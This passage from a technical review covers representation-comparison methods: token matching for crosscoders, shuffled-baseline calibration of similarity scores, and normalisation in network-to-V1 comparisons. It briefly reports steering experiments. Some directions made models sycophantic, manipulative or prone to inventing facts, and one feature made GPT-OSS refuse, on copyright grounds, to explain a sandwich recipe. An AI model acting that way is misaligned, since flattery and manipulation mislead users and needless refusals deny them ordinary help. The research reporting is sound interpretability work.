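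Keeping the last token of a matched window makes sense because an activation in these models can depend only on its own token and earlier ones, so by the end of the window both models have processed exactly the same characters. Jiralerspong and Bricken justify the choice more cautiously, saying they hope the last activation captures the meaning of the whole window.

Before each comparison, the algorithm skips whitespace tokens and special tokens, which are markers outside the text, such as the one that opens a speaker's turn. If two windows never match, they grow until they reach the end of the text. The algorithm then returns only the pairs it found before the mismatch, so an unmatched character in the tenth word of a thousand-word text leaves the remaining 990 words unpaired.

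Training removes some further positions. Jiralerspong and Bricken left any activation more than twice as long as the batch median out of the loss. Qwen produces activations up to ten times the median length, especially at the first token of a text, so the crosscoder learns little about that position. (A later section covers an extension of the algorithm to four models.)

### What the success rate leaves open

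Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the algorithm on 1,000 texts for each pair of models. It aligned 992 texts for Llama and Qwen and 991 for GPT-OSS and the DeepSeek model. Chats made up seven of the eight failures for the first pair and seven of the nine for the second. If the sample was split evenly between chats and web texts, as the training data was, about 1.4% of chats failed for each pair, compared with 0.2% of web texts for the first pair and 0.4% for the second. Fourteen of the 17 failures involved special characters, including curly quotation marks, emoji, arrows and the characters that draw boxes in program output.

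Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that these failures don't prevent the discovery of important features, because the training set is large and the same features also occur in text that did align. This argument is convincing for features that appear in ordinary prose, but weaker for features tied to the characters that stop the algorithm.

The success rate is the share of texts in which the algorithm reaches the end, however many activations it discards inside wide windows. A match shows only that the characters agree. Suppose a drug's name is one token in Llama and three in Qwen, and a feature for drug names is active on Qwen's second token but has faded by the third. Llama's activation then contains the feature, but the Qwen activation paired with it, from the third token, doesn't. The crosscoder may therefore learn a feature exclusive to Llama, even though both models represent the drug.

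Even when a single token in one model matches a single token in the other, the models can have different information about the next character. In *Are you going to finish that?*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a small Llama model the text "natural language processin" and found that it put a probability of only 0.002 on "g" coming next. "Processing" is normally a single token, so the split into "process" and "in" was evidence that the word was not "processing". By the same logic, a model whose vocabulary includes "dogs" can infer from the token "dog" that no "s" follows, while a model without a "dogs" token can't. It is unclear how much this difference affects activations in the middle layers.

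An analyst could test the matching rule by retraining only on positions where a single Llama token matches a single Qwen token, then checking which exclusive features still appear. Each of Jiralerspong and Bricken's training runs took about a day on one graphics processor.

### The missing template tokens

Chat templates use special tokens to mark where each turn in a conversation begins and ends. These tokens differ between developers and have no ordinary text to match, so the easy solution is to skip them. But skipping them also removes positions where important computation seems to happen in chat models.

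*Overcoming sparsity artifacts in crosscoders to interpret chat-tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and chat versions of a small Gemma model from Google. The two versions share a tokenizer, so the comparison could include the template tokens. Many of the features specific to the chat version were active mainly on those tokens. One plausible reason is that by the last template token before a reply, the model has processed the whole request but generated nothing, so this is a natural place to represent whether to refuse. A later section covers the paper's main subject, which is how the sparsity penalty makes features falsely appear exclusive to one model.

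Jiralerspong and Bricken's crosscoders can still find refusal features that are active on ordinary words, and they found one in GPT-OSS. A feature active only on the markers would be missing from both the shared and the exclusive lists. An analyst could recover some of the marker positions by pairing markers by role, for example by matching the last marker before the reply in each model.

### Reserving features for each model

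The standard crosscoder's loss favours shared features, so Jiralerspong and Bricken changed the design. Their dedicated feature crosscoder divides the dictionary in advance into a set I_A for model A, a set I_B for model B and a shared set I_S:

x̂ᴬ is rebuilt from the features in I_A and I_S

x̂ᴮ is rebuilt from the features in I_B and I_S

The loss still adds up both models' errors, plus a small term that revives inactive features. A feature in I_A has no direction in model B, so model B's errors don't affect the feature's training. The main version reserved 5% of the dictionary, or about 6,550 features, for each model and reconstructed the activations as well as the standard design did. The number of exclusive features is set in advance and doesn't measure how much the models differ. Two copies of the same model would also get about 6,550 each.

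Jiralerspong and Bricken had Claude Opus 4.1 describe each of these features from the texts that activated it most and flag the features that looked relevant to safety or ideology. They then steered the models by adding a feature's direction to the activations as the model generated text.

Qwen had a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. When asked about Tiananmen Square, Qwen refused to answer. Strengthening the feature made it write propaganda, while weakening the feature led to a more truthful answer. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism. GPT-OSS unexpectedly had one that controlled copyright refusals. Strengthening it made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The DeepSeek model also had a Party feature, but this is not an independent replication because the model is built on Qwen.

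They limit the claim to representations. An exclusive Party feature in Qwen means that Llama has no direct linear counterpart to that direction, but Llama may still contain information about the subject.

They also repeated the comparison of Llama and Qwen with different designs, reserved shares and random seeds:

| Crosscoder | Exclusive to Qwen | Exclusive to Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Party alignment | American political discourse |
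| 1% reserved per model | Party alignment | American exceptionalism |
| 3% reserved | Party alignment, Chinese lending | American exceptionalism |
| 5% reserved, seed 1 | Party alignment, Hong Kong, Taiwan, Chinese lending, Falun Gong, COVID-19 | American exceptionalism, Native Americans, conservative opposition |
| 5% reserved, seed 2 | Party alignment, Taiwan, South China Sea | None |
| 5% reserved, seed 3 | Party alignment, Hong Kong, Chinese lending | American exceptionalism |

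Jiralerspong and Bricken conclude that the dedicated design finds more features. In their main text they credit the standard crosscoder with only one, a less exclusive version of the Party feature, although their summary of the runs also lists American political discourse. The Party feature appears in every row, so it is robust to these choices. The evidence that reserving features produces a longer list is much weaker, because changing the seed alone moved the count from nine features to three, and the standard design had only one run.

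The standard crosscoder's list also depends on a cut-off. Its two features ranked 1,898th and 6,063rd by relative decoder norm, so an analyst who inspected only the 1,310 most exclusive features, the same number that the 1% version reserves, would have missed both. All six runs used the same matching rule, so comparing them can't show how much the list depends on that rule.

### Exclusive features that look shared

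Most of the reserved features have no obvious connection to either developer. In a random sample of features with the highest possible exclusivity score, one Llama feature concerned hiking trails and one Qwen feature concerned leap years. Both models also had supposedly exclusive features for hacking, violence, medical misinformation and attempts to bypass safety rules. Jiralerspong and Bricken think the crosscoder may have failed to match these duplicates, since both models refuse such requests in similar ways. They also suggest the two models may produce the same behaviour through different internal mechanisms.

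Mismatched positions would also create duplicates, for instance if a feature for violence activated one matched position later in Qwen than in Llama.

The exclusivity score was meant to separate real differences from false ones. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained an affine map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate a feature's direction from one model to the other. They steered each model with its version of the direction, and Claude rated how similar the effects were from 1 to 5. The score is 6 minus that rating. The dedicated design's features scored higher on average than the standard design's, and the Party and American exceptionalism features both scored 5.

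They describe the map as independent of the crosscoder. It doesn't use the dictionary, but it also learns from paired activations, so someone still has to match the tokens. A poor map also gives the same result as a real difference between the models. For example, Llama has a feature for floating islands, and the mapped version made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". The judge found no similarity, so the feature scored 5. A failed transfer is a more likely explanation than Llama alone representing islands.

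### Two tests of the shared dictionary

Because nobody knows the true features of a real model, Jiralerspong and Bricken also built a toy comparison with 2,048 known concepts, including 51 exclusive to each model. Each concept was a random direction, and model B's directions were a randomly transformed version of model A's. The design that reserves features for each model recovered more of the exclusive concepts than the standard one, especially when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts. It also produced more false positives, which were either shared concepts assigned to reserved features or features that matched no concept. Every design learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, but the delay was shorter with reserved features.

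Jiralerspong and Bricken consider the extra false positives worth accepting in a safety audit, because missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. That depends on how much work the checks take. The main comparison of Llama and Qwen left 9,262 exclusive features that were active and interpretable, too many to inspect by hand, so the audit relies heavily on automated flagging. The toy data contain no tokens, and every pair of activations is correctly matched by construction, so the toy experiment tests the crosscoder's design but not the matching rule.

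The evidence offered for the matching itself is a transfer of steering vectors. Jiralerspong and Bricken took directions in Llama that make it sycophantic, evil or prone to invent facts, which they had found without the crosscoder. For each vector vᴬ they picked the ten shared features whose Llama directions were closest to it and averaged the same features' Qwen directions:

vᴮ = Σ wᵢdᵢᴮ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = cos(dᵢᴬ, vᴬ)

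They then rescaled vᴮ to the length of vᴬ. With the sycophantic vector, Qwen flattered the user much as Llama did. The evil vector made Llama nihilistic and Qwen manipulative, and the third made both models invent Nobel Prize winners. No single feature had a cosine similarity above 0.38 with any of the three vectors, so the crosscoder had not already learned these directions as individual features.

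This is decent evidence that the shared features link related directions in the two models. It is weaker evidence that individual tokens were matched correctly, because a trait like sycophancy affects a whole reply and could still appear if many tokens were mismatched. The test also uses only shared features, while the study's main claims concern exclusive ones. A control with ten randomly chosen shared features would have shown how much of the effect depended on the choice of features.

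### Tokenizers as a confounder

Llama and Qwen differ in architecture, training data and tokenizer, so an exclusive feature could come from any of these. To isolate the effect of the tokenizer, Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 language models with about a billion parameters each, using the same architecture, data mix and number of training steps. The starting weights were also the same, including the initial vector for any token that two vocabularies share.

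The models still differed in their performance on standard benchmarks and in how well they handled typing errors, unusual Unicode characters and other changes that affect tokenization. The model that reads single bytes and the one with an unconventional tokenizer called TokenMonster coped best with these changes. The comparison is imperfect because equal numbers of tokens can contain different amounts of text. A hundred billion tokens came to about 100 gigabytes for the byte-level model and 471 for the one with Gemma 2's tokenizer. As a check, Altıntaş and colleagues trained four more models on equal amounts of text.

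These results concern behaviour, not activations, but the models could also serve to test the crosscoder directly. If an analyst trained a crosscoder on two of these models, any features exclusive to one model would have to come from differences in the tokenizer or the amount of text, or from chance.

Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, measured how quickly nine sentence-embedding models, which turn a sentence into one vector, get worse as their input becomes noisier. They measured disagreement among the models as the standard deviation of their degradation curves divided by the mean. This spread was 2.2% when they deleted whole words and 14.2% when they replaced random characters. Within a group of models that shared one tokenizer, the spread under character noise was only 5.6%, and within another group it was 8.6%.

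Deleting a word leaves the other tokens unchanged, but changing one character can split a familiar word into several unrelated fragments, and each tokenizer splits it differently. At a noise level of 10%, one character edit changed about three tokens, while one word deletion changed between one and two. Models that share a tokenizer often have other things in common, so the narrower spread within groups may not be due to the tokenizer alone. Two further experiments support the tokenizer explanation. A model that reads single characters kept 70% of its performance when a tenth of the characters were replaced, while three conventional models trained the same way kept 49% to 55%. When Tao and colleagues replaced the same number of characters in longer blocks, which break up fewer words, the spread fell from 14.3% to 5.6%.

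For 18 language models that generate text, the spread was much smaller, at 2.0% under word deletion and 4.8% under character noise. The study measures how outputs change, so it doesn't show how much a tokenizer shifts a similarity score on clean text. It does suggest that the tokenizer affects comparisons most when the text contains misspellings or scanning errors.

Tokenizers don't explain every difference. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, compared how language models and text-embedding models represent single English words. They moved down a frequency list in windows of 500 words and found that nearest-neighbour overlap was higher for common words than rare ones. Rare words are usually split into more tokens, which could have produced this result, so they repeated the analysis using only words that are a single token in every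 model. The trend persisted.

The reported check covers only one measure, overlap with ten neighbours, and only that measure's link with word frequency. It also compares one vector per word, so it doesn't require deciding which token corresponds to which. The result is good evidence that the number of tokens did not create that trend, but it doesn't apply to a list of features that a crosscoder finds token by token.

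### Other ways to match tokens

Keeping the last token is one of several ways to represent a window. An analyst could also average the activations in the window, or match by character span, which means recording where each token starts and ends and weighting its activation by the number of characters it covers. The table shows the results for a feature in model B that is 1 on one of the two tokens in "1989" and 0 on the other.

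| Rule | What represents "1989" in model B | Feature active only on "198" | Feature active only on "9" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | The activation of "9" | 0 | 1 |
| Average | The mean of both activations | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Character span | Both activations, weighted 3 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Averaging and character spans keep some information from every token but weaken features, much as interpolation did with image patches. They also mix in activations computed before the model has processed the whole window. At "198", for example, model B has not yet received the rest of the year. This matters less for embedding models in which each token's activation can depend on the whole sentence. When the comparison needs only one vector per text, averaging makes token matching unnecessary, and Bangachev and colleagues used it for their language models.

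Word-level matching changes where the windows end. If both tokenizers split "unhappiness" into "un" and "happiness", Jiralerspong and Bricken's algorithm produces two pairs and a word-level rule produces one. The analyst gets fewer positions, but they are easier to interpret. *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (Liu, Ram and colleagues, 2026) uses word-level matching to let models with different tokenizers learn from one another's answers. The method records which characters each token covers, adds up one model's log-probabilities within each word and divides the total equally among the other model's tokens for that word. Log-probabilities can be added this way because their sum is the log-probability of the whole word. Activations have no equivalent rule for combining tokens, so the analyst would still have to choose between the last token's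 activation and some kind of average.

Matching by words also requires word boundaries that line up with token boundaries. Liu and colleagues used spaces to mark words, which works for English but not for Chinese, which has no spaces between words. Xu and colleagues used software to find the words in Chinese Wikipedia and counted how often a word ended in the middle of a token. The rate was 24.5% with Llama 3's tokenizer and 20.0% with Qwen 3's. In Python code, 68% of the boundaries after punctuation marks fell inside a token with either tokenizer. For German, they also counted the boundaries between the parts of compound words, and the rates were 37.8% for Llama 3 and 6.5% for Qwen 3. A rule that matched those parts would fail almost six times as often for Llama as for Qwen, which could by itself make the two models look different.

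## Width and layer choice: the claim that models converge as they grow

Researchers who compare language models with vision models usually average each text's tokens into one vector, so they don't have to match tokens, but they still have to choose how many inputs to use and which layers to compare. Both choices affect the best-known claim in this field, that neural networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow. Two groups reanalysed the evidence in 2026 and reached narrower conclusions, but they disagree about how much of the original claim holds.

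### The original measurements

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh and colleagues proposed that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Images and sentences correspond to the shadows, and a network trained on enough of either should learn the same model of the world that produced them. They gave three reasons to expect this. Fewer representations work for a network that has to perform many tasks, a larger network is more likely to find the best one, and large networks tend towards simple solutions.

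"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places and found that models that could solve more tasks were more alike. It then compared language models with vision models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. It used the class token at every layer of each vision model and the average over the caption's tokens at every layer of each language model. The last token alone gave no strong sign of similarity. It cut off extreme values, scaled each vector to length one and computed nearest-neighbour overlap with k = 10.

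This gave a score for each pair of vision and language layers. Huh and colleagues kept the highest score, a procedure inspired by the Brain-Score benchmark, which compares networks with brains. Language models that predicted text better tended to have higher best scores with the vision models. The scores reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and they left open whether this meant weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

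More capable models are usually wider and deeper. Gröger and colleagues showed that width and depth can each raise a similarity score even when the networks' representations are unrelated.

### How width raises the score

Take two unrelated networks and n inputs, and let every activation be a list of d independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. In terms of the two tables of inner products, K and L, linear CKA is:

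CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

An entry on the diagonal is the inner product of an activation with itself, which is about d in both tables. The entries off the diagonal average zero, and their squares average d. In the numerator the off-diagonal products cancel out, and only the n diagonal ones remain:

Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ ≈ n · d²

Σ Kᵢⱼ² ≈ n · d² + n² · d = nd(n + d)

CKA ≈ nd² / nd(n + d) = d / (n + d)

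With 1,000 inputs, two unrelated networks score about 0.43 if their layers are 768 wide and 0.80 if they are 4,096 wide. If the two layers have different widths, the score is the geometric mean of the scores for each width.

This baseline can look like a scaling trend because it is higher for larger, wider models. Suppose an analyst uses 1,024 inputs to compare a vision model of width 768 with language models of widths 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192. If all the activations were random, the scores would be about 0.46, 0.59 and 0.62.

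The inflation doesn't stop when the networks really are similar. Gröger and colleagues consider two networks whose matching units have correlation ρ, so that CKA would be ρ² with unlimited inputs. They prove that for a fixed number of inputs the score approaches 1 as the width grows, whatever the value of ρ. The calculation above, repeated for this case, gives

CKA ≈ (nρ² + d) / (n + d)

which is a weighted average of the true value and 1. A true similarity of 0.25 would appear as 0.58 at a width of 768 and as 0.85 at 4,096, again with 1,000 inputs. To bring the baseline for random activations below 0.05, an analyst needs at least 19 inputs per unit of width, or about 78,000 inputs for a layer 4,096 wide.

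Nearest-neighbour overlap has a much lower baseline. If two networks are unrelated, each of an input's k nearest neighbours in one network has a k/(n − 1) chance of also being among its k nearest neighbours in the other, where n is the number of inputs. The expected overlap equals that chance, so it doesn't depend on width. With 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs, the baseline is 0.0098. Width also had little effect on RSA in the simulations by Gröger and colleagues, where the baseline was near zero at every width they tried.

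Real activations are far from independent random numbers, and the formula for CKA can greatly overstate their baseline. Most layers concentrate their variance in a few directions. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along a layer's principal directions, the width that matters is

D = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

which equals d when all directions have the same variance and 1 when a single direction has all of it. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, in *Back into Plato's Cave*, examined one layer of DINOv2 and one of the language model OpenLLaMA on 5,000 images with long captions. The three strongest directions carried 27% of the variance in one layer and 31% in the other, which limits D to about 41 and 31. The average chance score for CKA would then be below 0.01. Other layers may have much higher baselines, so it is safer to measure the baseline for the actual activations than to calculate it from the width.

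Bangachev and colleagues also doubt that random matrices explain the width effect in real models. They suggest that wider layers have room for feature directions that interfere less with one another, which would make the inner products in different networks more alike. In the dictionaries they trained on 30 models, the directions overlapped less in wider models, while the raw activations showed no such pattern. If they are right, some of the extra similarity between wide models is genuine.

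Gröger and colleagues also tested real networks. They compared vision models of different widths from the same family on the same 1,024 images and measured the score that unrelated pairings could reach by chance. This score rose with the combined width of the two models, with a correlation of 0.88. That is good evidence that width raises the baseline in practice, although the correlation doesn't measure how large the rise is. Width could raise both chance similarity and real similarity, so the two explanations are compatible.

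### How the search over layers raises it

Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304. Suppose the networks are unrelated and the M scores vary by chance around a mean μ with a spread σ. The highest score tends to lie further above μ the larger M is. Gröger and colleagues prove that

E[max] ≤ μ + Cσ√(log M)

for a constant C. The argument assumes that the probability of a given score exceeding μ + t is at most exp(−t²/2σ²). The probability that at least one of M scores does so is then at most M times as large, and this bound falls below 1 only once t exceeds σ√(2 log M). That threshold is 3.2σ for 144 pairs and 3.9σ for 2,304. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the expected maximum would be about 2.6σ above the mean in the first case and 3.5σ in the second. Adjacent layers resemble each other, so a real search has fewer independent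 chances than this.

How much the effect matters in practice depends on σ. For nearest-neighbour overlap with k = 10 and 1,024 inputs, σ is about 0.001 if the inputs' neighbour sets vary independently. The best of 2,304 unrelated pairs would then score about 0.013 instead of 0.010, a negligible increase compared with a reported 0.16. The search can distort CKA scores more, because it favours the layers with the highest chance baselines. Deeper models have more of these layers and are usually wider too.

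### Calibrating against shuffled pairs

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by measuring the baseline directly. For images and captions the procedure is:

1. Pair each image with its own caption, score every pair of layers and keep the maximum, T.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each image gets a random one, using the same shuffle at every layer.
3. Score every pair of layers again and keep the new maximum.
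4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 200 times.
5. Sort T together with the shuffled maxima and take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold τ. With 200 shuffles this is the 191st of 201 values.
6. Report max(0, (T − τ) / (1 − τ)).

Shuffling destroys only the correspondence between the networks and leaves each network's activations intact, including their width and any outliers. The result is 0 when the real maximum is at or below the threshold, and a perfect score stays at 1.

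Because the reported similarity is the maximum over all pairs of layers, the shuffled runs have to repeat that search. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum doesn't work, because about 5% of unrelated pairs exceed their own threshold. That is about seven of 144 pairs, or about 115 of 2,304, so the maximum will nearly always look like real similarity. Each shuffled run uses the same shuffle for all layers, because separate shuffles would remove the resemblance between adjacent layers and give the search more independent chances than it really had.

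Calibration can reverse a ranking. Suppose a pair of wide models scores 0.70 with a threshold of 0.65, and a pair of narrow models scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.45. The calibrated scores are 0.14 and 0.27, so the narrow pair now scores higher. In the earlier example of units with correlation ρ, subtracting the average chance score d/(n + d) and rescaling recovers the true value, ρ².

The procedure takes little compute because shuffling only rearranges the tables of relations, without running the networks again. On an old consumer graphics card, 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds per pair of layers for linear CKA and 52 milliseconds for nearest-neighbour overlap.

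CKA also has an analytical correction, called debiased CKA. The chance score comes from the diagonals of the two tables, so debiased CKA sets the diagonals to zero and adjusts the remaining sums. In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, it agreed closely with calibrated CKA. However, it corrects each pair of layers separately and doesn't remove the effect of searching over layer pairs.

### What survived calibration

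Gröger and colleagues repeated the original comparison with 12 language models and 17 vision models on the same kind of data, 1,024 captioned Wikipedia images. For each measure they correlated the similarity score with the language models' ranking by capability:

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a Gaussian kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
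| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity (DINOv2 only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Procrustes similarity measures how closely one set of activations fits the other after the best rotation. The trend in nearest-neighbour overlap hardly changed, while the trends in the global measures weakened a great deal. Gröger and colleagues describe calibrated CKA as showing no systematic increase with model size, although a correlation of 0.45 is still a trend, if a weaker one.

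All 204 pairs of models still scored significantly above their shuffled baselines, on both global and local measures. The doubt is about whether global similarity grows with capability, which is the part of the evidence that suggested convergence.

Gröger and colleagues use these results to propose a weaker claim, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, networks converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them. The researchers found the same pattern for video. As the language model grew, calibrated CKA showed no trend, while neighbour overlap rose only for the larger video encoders.

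The evidence about distances is weaker than the evidence about neighbours. It comes mainly from CKA with a very narrow Gaussian kernel, which converts a distance r to a similarity of exp(−r²/2σ²) with σ = 0.1. After calibration, this measure found no similarity for most pairs. Koepke and colleagues report that on 1,024 Wikipedia images, the average cosine similarity between an image and its nearest neighbour in DINOv2 is 0.80. If the vectors have length one, as in the original protocol, r² is about 0.4 and the kernel gives exp(−20), or about two billionths. Nearly every off-diagonal entry is then practically zero, so the measure can't detect agreement about distances. With σ = 0.5, the calibrated scores were significant and rose with model size before levelling off.

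RSA, which is not in the table, differs from the other global measures in that it kept a strong trend after calibration among the 19 language models that Huh and colleagues had used. Koepke and colleagues calibrated RSA in the same way, including the search over layers, and compared the scores with the models' performance. Performance on two language benchmarks explained 60% and 69% of the variance in the RSA scores, which corresponds to correlations of about 0.8. It explained only 21% and 32% of the variance in calibrated linear CKA scores, close to the result that Gröger and colleagues obtained.

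### How local the agreement is

In a collection of 1,024 images, an image's ten nearest neighbours are the nearest 1%, and some of them may have little in common with that image. Koepke and colleagues searched for the neighbours of the same 1,024 images in larger collections. The overlap between DINOv2's and OpenLLaMA's neighbours fell from 0.135 with the original collection to 0.008 with 15 million images. When they instead compared the nearest 1% of each collection, the overlap stayed about the same.

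Chance can't explain the drop. The null baseline for ten neighbours is under 0.01 even in the small collection and about one in 1.5 million in the largest, so the remaining overlap is far above it. The measure can also still detect similarity in large collections. For a single nearest neighbour, overlap between two OpenLLaMA models of different sizes stayed between 0.59 and 0.62 as the collection grew to a million, and overlap between two DINOv2 models stayed between 0.35 and 0.45.

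Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models agree about broad categories but arrange the details differently. Given a photograph of a car, a vision model may pick another car in the same pose, while the language model picks a caption about the same make. On this reading, the neighbourhoods that survived calibration were not very local, so their survival is not evidence that the models agree about details.

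They also estimated how high a score could reasonably go by comparing models of the same kind. On ImageNet with long captions, vision and language models were 83% to 92% as similar as two vision models when measured by CKA, but only 51% to 58% as similar when measured by RSA. CKA depends mostly on the strongest directions of variation, and the top three accounted for 80% of its score. RSA also counts weaker directions, where the two kinds of model disagree. Both scores were well above chance, so comparing them with a shuffled baseline would not have revealed this difference.

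The captions also affect measured similarity. When Koepke and colleagues replaced the short Wikipedia captions with machine-written descriptions of increasing length, calibrated RSA rose from 0.48 to 0.64 and calibrated CKA from 0.66 to 0.82 before levelling off. Gröger and colleagues used the original captions, which limited how much similarity they could find.

Nearest-neighbour overlap, which held up best after calibration, is also the measure most sensitive to changes in the data. When Koepke and colleagues increased the number of images per caption to 12, the overlap fell from 0.119 to 0.012, while RSA and CKA hardly changed. The overlap fell because an image's nearest neighbours were now other images with the same caption, while the caption's nearest neighbours were still different captions.

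Newer language models don't seem to continue the trend. Koepke and colleagues fitted a line to the 19 older models and used it to predict the neighbour overlap of 36 newer ones. The line predicted worse than guessing the newer models' average on four benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge. It had some predictive value on two benchmarks closer to plain language modelling, but with calibrated RSA and CKA it failed on all six. They used the same four versions of DINOv2 as the vision models throughout, so they did not test what happens when language and vision models both improve.

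### What beating a shuffled baseline leaves open

Calibration tests the hypothesis that two sets of activations have no relationship. That hypothesis is easy to reject when the models processed the same images or their descriptions. If 1,000 images come from 50 categories, two models that agree only on the categories will score well above a baseline that shuffles all the images. To find out whether they agree on anything else, an analyst has to shuffle images only within each category. Gröger and colleagues recommend such restricted shuffles when the inputs come in groups, because the ordinary test assumes that the inputs are interchangeable.

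Calibrated scores can also reflect structure in the inputs. Networks with random weights can agree because they receive the same inputs, and shuffling destroys this agreement just as it destroys learned agreement, so calibration counts both as real. Gröger and colleagues fed the same inputs to unrelated random networks and found that calibrated CKA stayed at zero, but their inputs were random noise, which has much less structure to preserve than photographs. A second baseline that uses untrained networks on the real images would separate learned agreement from agreement due to the inputs.

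A similarity score above chance also can't establish that models represent reality in the same way. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical reply to Huh and colleagues, raises the disjunction problem. If an internal state occurs in response to dogs and also to foxes that look like dogs, correlation alone can't settle whether it represents dogs or anything that looks like a dog. This question could remain open for two models even if their representations matched perfectly. The paper suggests studying how models use their representations in tasks, which no similarity score measures.

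### Other ways to choose layers

Taking the best match is one of four common options. The table compares them for a 12-layer and a 48-layer network.

| Rule | Scores computed | What the result describes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best match | 576 | The most similar pair of layers | The maximum rises with the number of pairs |
| Equal relative depth | 12, if every layer of the smaller network enters | Layers the same fraction of the way through | The networks may reach similar stages at different depths |
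| Fixed layer | 1 | One pair chosen in advance, such as the two last layers | The similarity may lie elsewhere |
| Full map | 576 | How similarity varies across all pairs | There is no single number to rank |

*The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025) gives an idea of how much the choice of layer can matter. It used CKA to compare every layer of many convolutional image networks. The average score was 0.45. The standard deviation was 0.20 for individual pairs of layers but only 0.05 for whole networks, which were scored from their most comparable layers. These two figures aren't strictly comparable, because combining many layers into one score narrows the spread. Still, a difference of 0.20 between layers is nearly as large as the full range of network scores, from 0.32 to 0.57.

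The scores were highest in the early layers, fell in the middle and rose again in some of the final layers. An analyst who compared only an early layer would therefore find the networks more alike than one who compared only a middle layer. Width might contribute to the early peak. The first layer of a standard ResNet produces 64 grids of 112 by 112 numbers, or 802,816 numbers per image, so its scores could be high by chance without a correction.

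Klause and Bunzel also found that networks were less similar the more they differed in number of layers. DenseNets, which are deep and have an unusual design, had low similarity scores with all other types of network. Greater depth therefore doesn't always raise a score. When the score is the single best match between layers, a deeper network has more chances of a high score, but a score built from many layers can fall if some of them have no good counterpart.

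The last layer is a convenient fixed choice but not always a good one. The full title of *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) includes the phrase "Intermediate-Layer Advantage", referring to comparisons between language models and brain activity. Comparing layers at equal relative depth avoids both a large search and reliance on a single arbitrary layer, but there seems to be no published test of whether it would preserve the trends found with the best-matching layers.

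Some conclusions don't depend on the rule for choosing layers. Koepke and colleagues chose the best pair of layers with 1,024 images and kept that pair for all larger collections. The overlap for small k fell as the collection grew. It fell in the same way when they searched for the best pair again at every size, so an unlucky choice of layers had not caused the drop.

Calibration removes only the part of the search effect that is due to chance. If similarity really varies between layers, as Klause and Bunzel found, a deeper network is still more likely to contain one layer that matches well. The maximum is then accurate for the best pair of layers but may not represent the networks as a whole. A full map shows whether the match is isolated or extends over many layers. A later section gives measurements from speech models of what is lost by reporting only the best layer.

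An analyst who needs a single score can choose the pair of layers on one set of inputs and compute the score on another, so that a pair that scored highest by chance loses its advantage. In some of their ImageNet comparisons, Koepke and colleagues used 5 images per category to choose the layers and 15 to compute the reported score.

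## Centring and scaling units: untrained and trained networks as models of visual cortex

A network's units differ in their average activation and in how much they vary across inputs. An analyst can leave these differences in, subtract each unit's mean over the inputs (centring), or also divide by its standard deviation (z-scoring). Leutenegger (2026), in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation*, shows that this choice can reverse a conclusion. Leutenegger had earlier reported that a network matched the primary visual cortex better with random weights than after training. Other groups had published similar results, which would suggest that much of early vision comes from architecture rather than learning.

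### Two brain datasets and one small network

Both datasets use fMRI, which estimates neural activity from blood flow in small cubes of tissue called voxels. The region of interest is V1, the primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex.

In the THINGS dataset, three people each saw 720 images of different objects once, all within a single scanning session. In the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), eight people saw the same 515 photographs three times each, spread over up to 30 sessions. For THINGS, Leutenegger had z-scored each voxel over all 9,840 trials in a person's experiment, whereas the NSD documentation recommends z-scoring within each session.

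The main network was a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a collection of images 32 pixels wide. Leutenegger compared five trained copies with five untrained ones, averaging each of the 32 channels in the first block of layers over the whole image. Each image gave 32 numbers from the network and one response per voxel from the brain. RSA correlated the distances between images in the network with the distances between the same images in V1. The results below are the untrained network's RSA score minus the trained network's, so a positive number means the untrained network scored higher.

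### From 36 combinations to 28 analyses

The original result came from one combination of choices: raw units, correlation distance, and voxels z-scored over the whole experiment. Leutenegger crossed three choices to see how much depended on them:

- Network units could stay raw, or be centred, divided by their standard deviation, or both.
- The distance could be correlation, cosine or Euclidean.
- Voxels could keep their original normalisation, or be centred or z-scored again over the 720 images.

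This gives 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations, but some are the same analysis. Euclidean distance depends only on the difference between two patterns, so subtracting the same mean from both doesn't change the distance. The 12 Euclidean combinations therefore reduce to four, depending on whether the units are scaled and whether the voxels are scaled. Adding the other 24 gives 28 distinct analyses.

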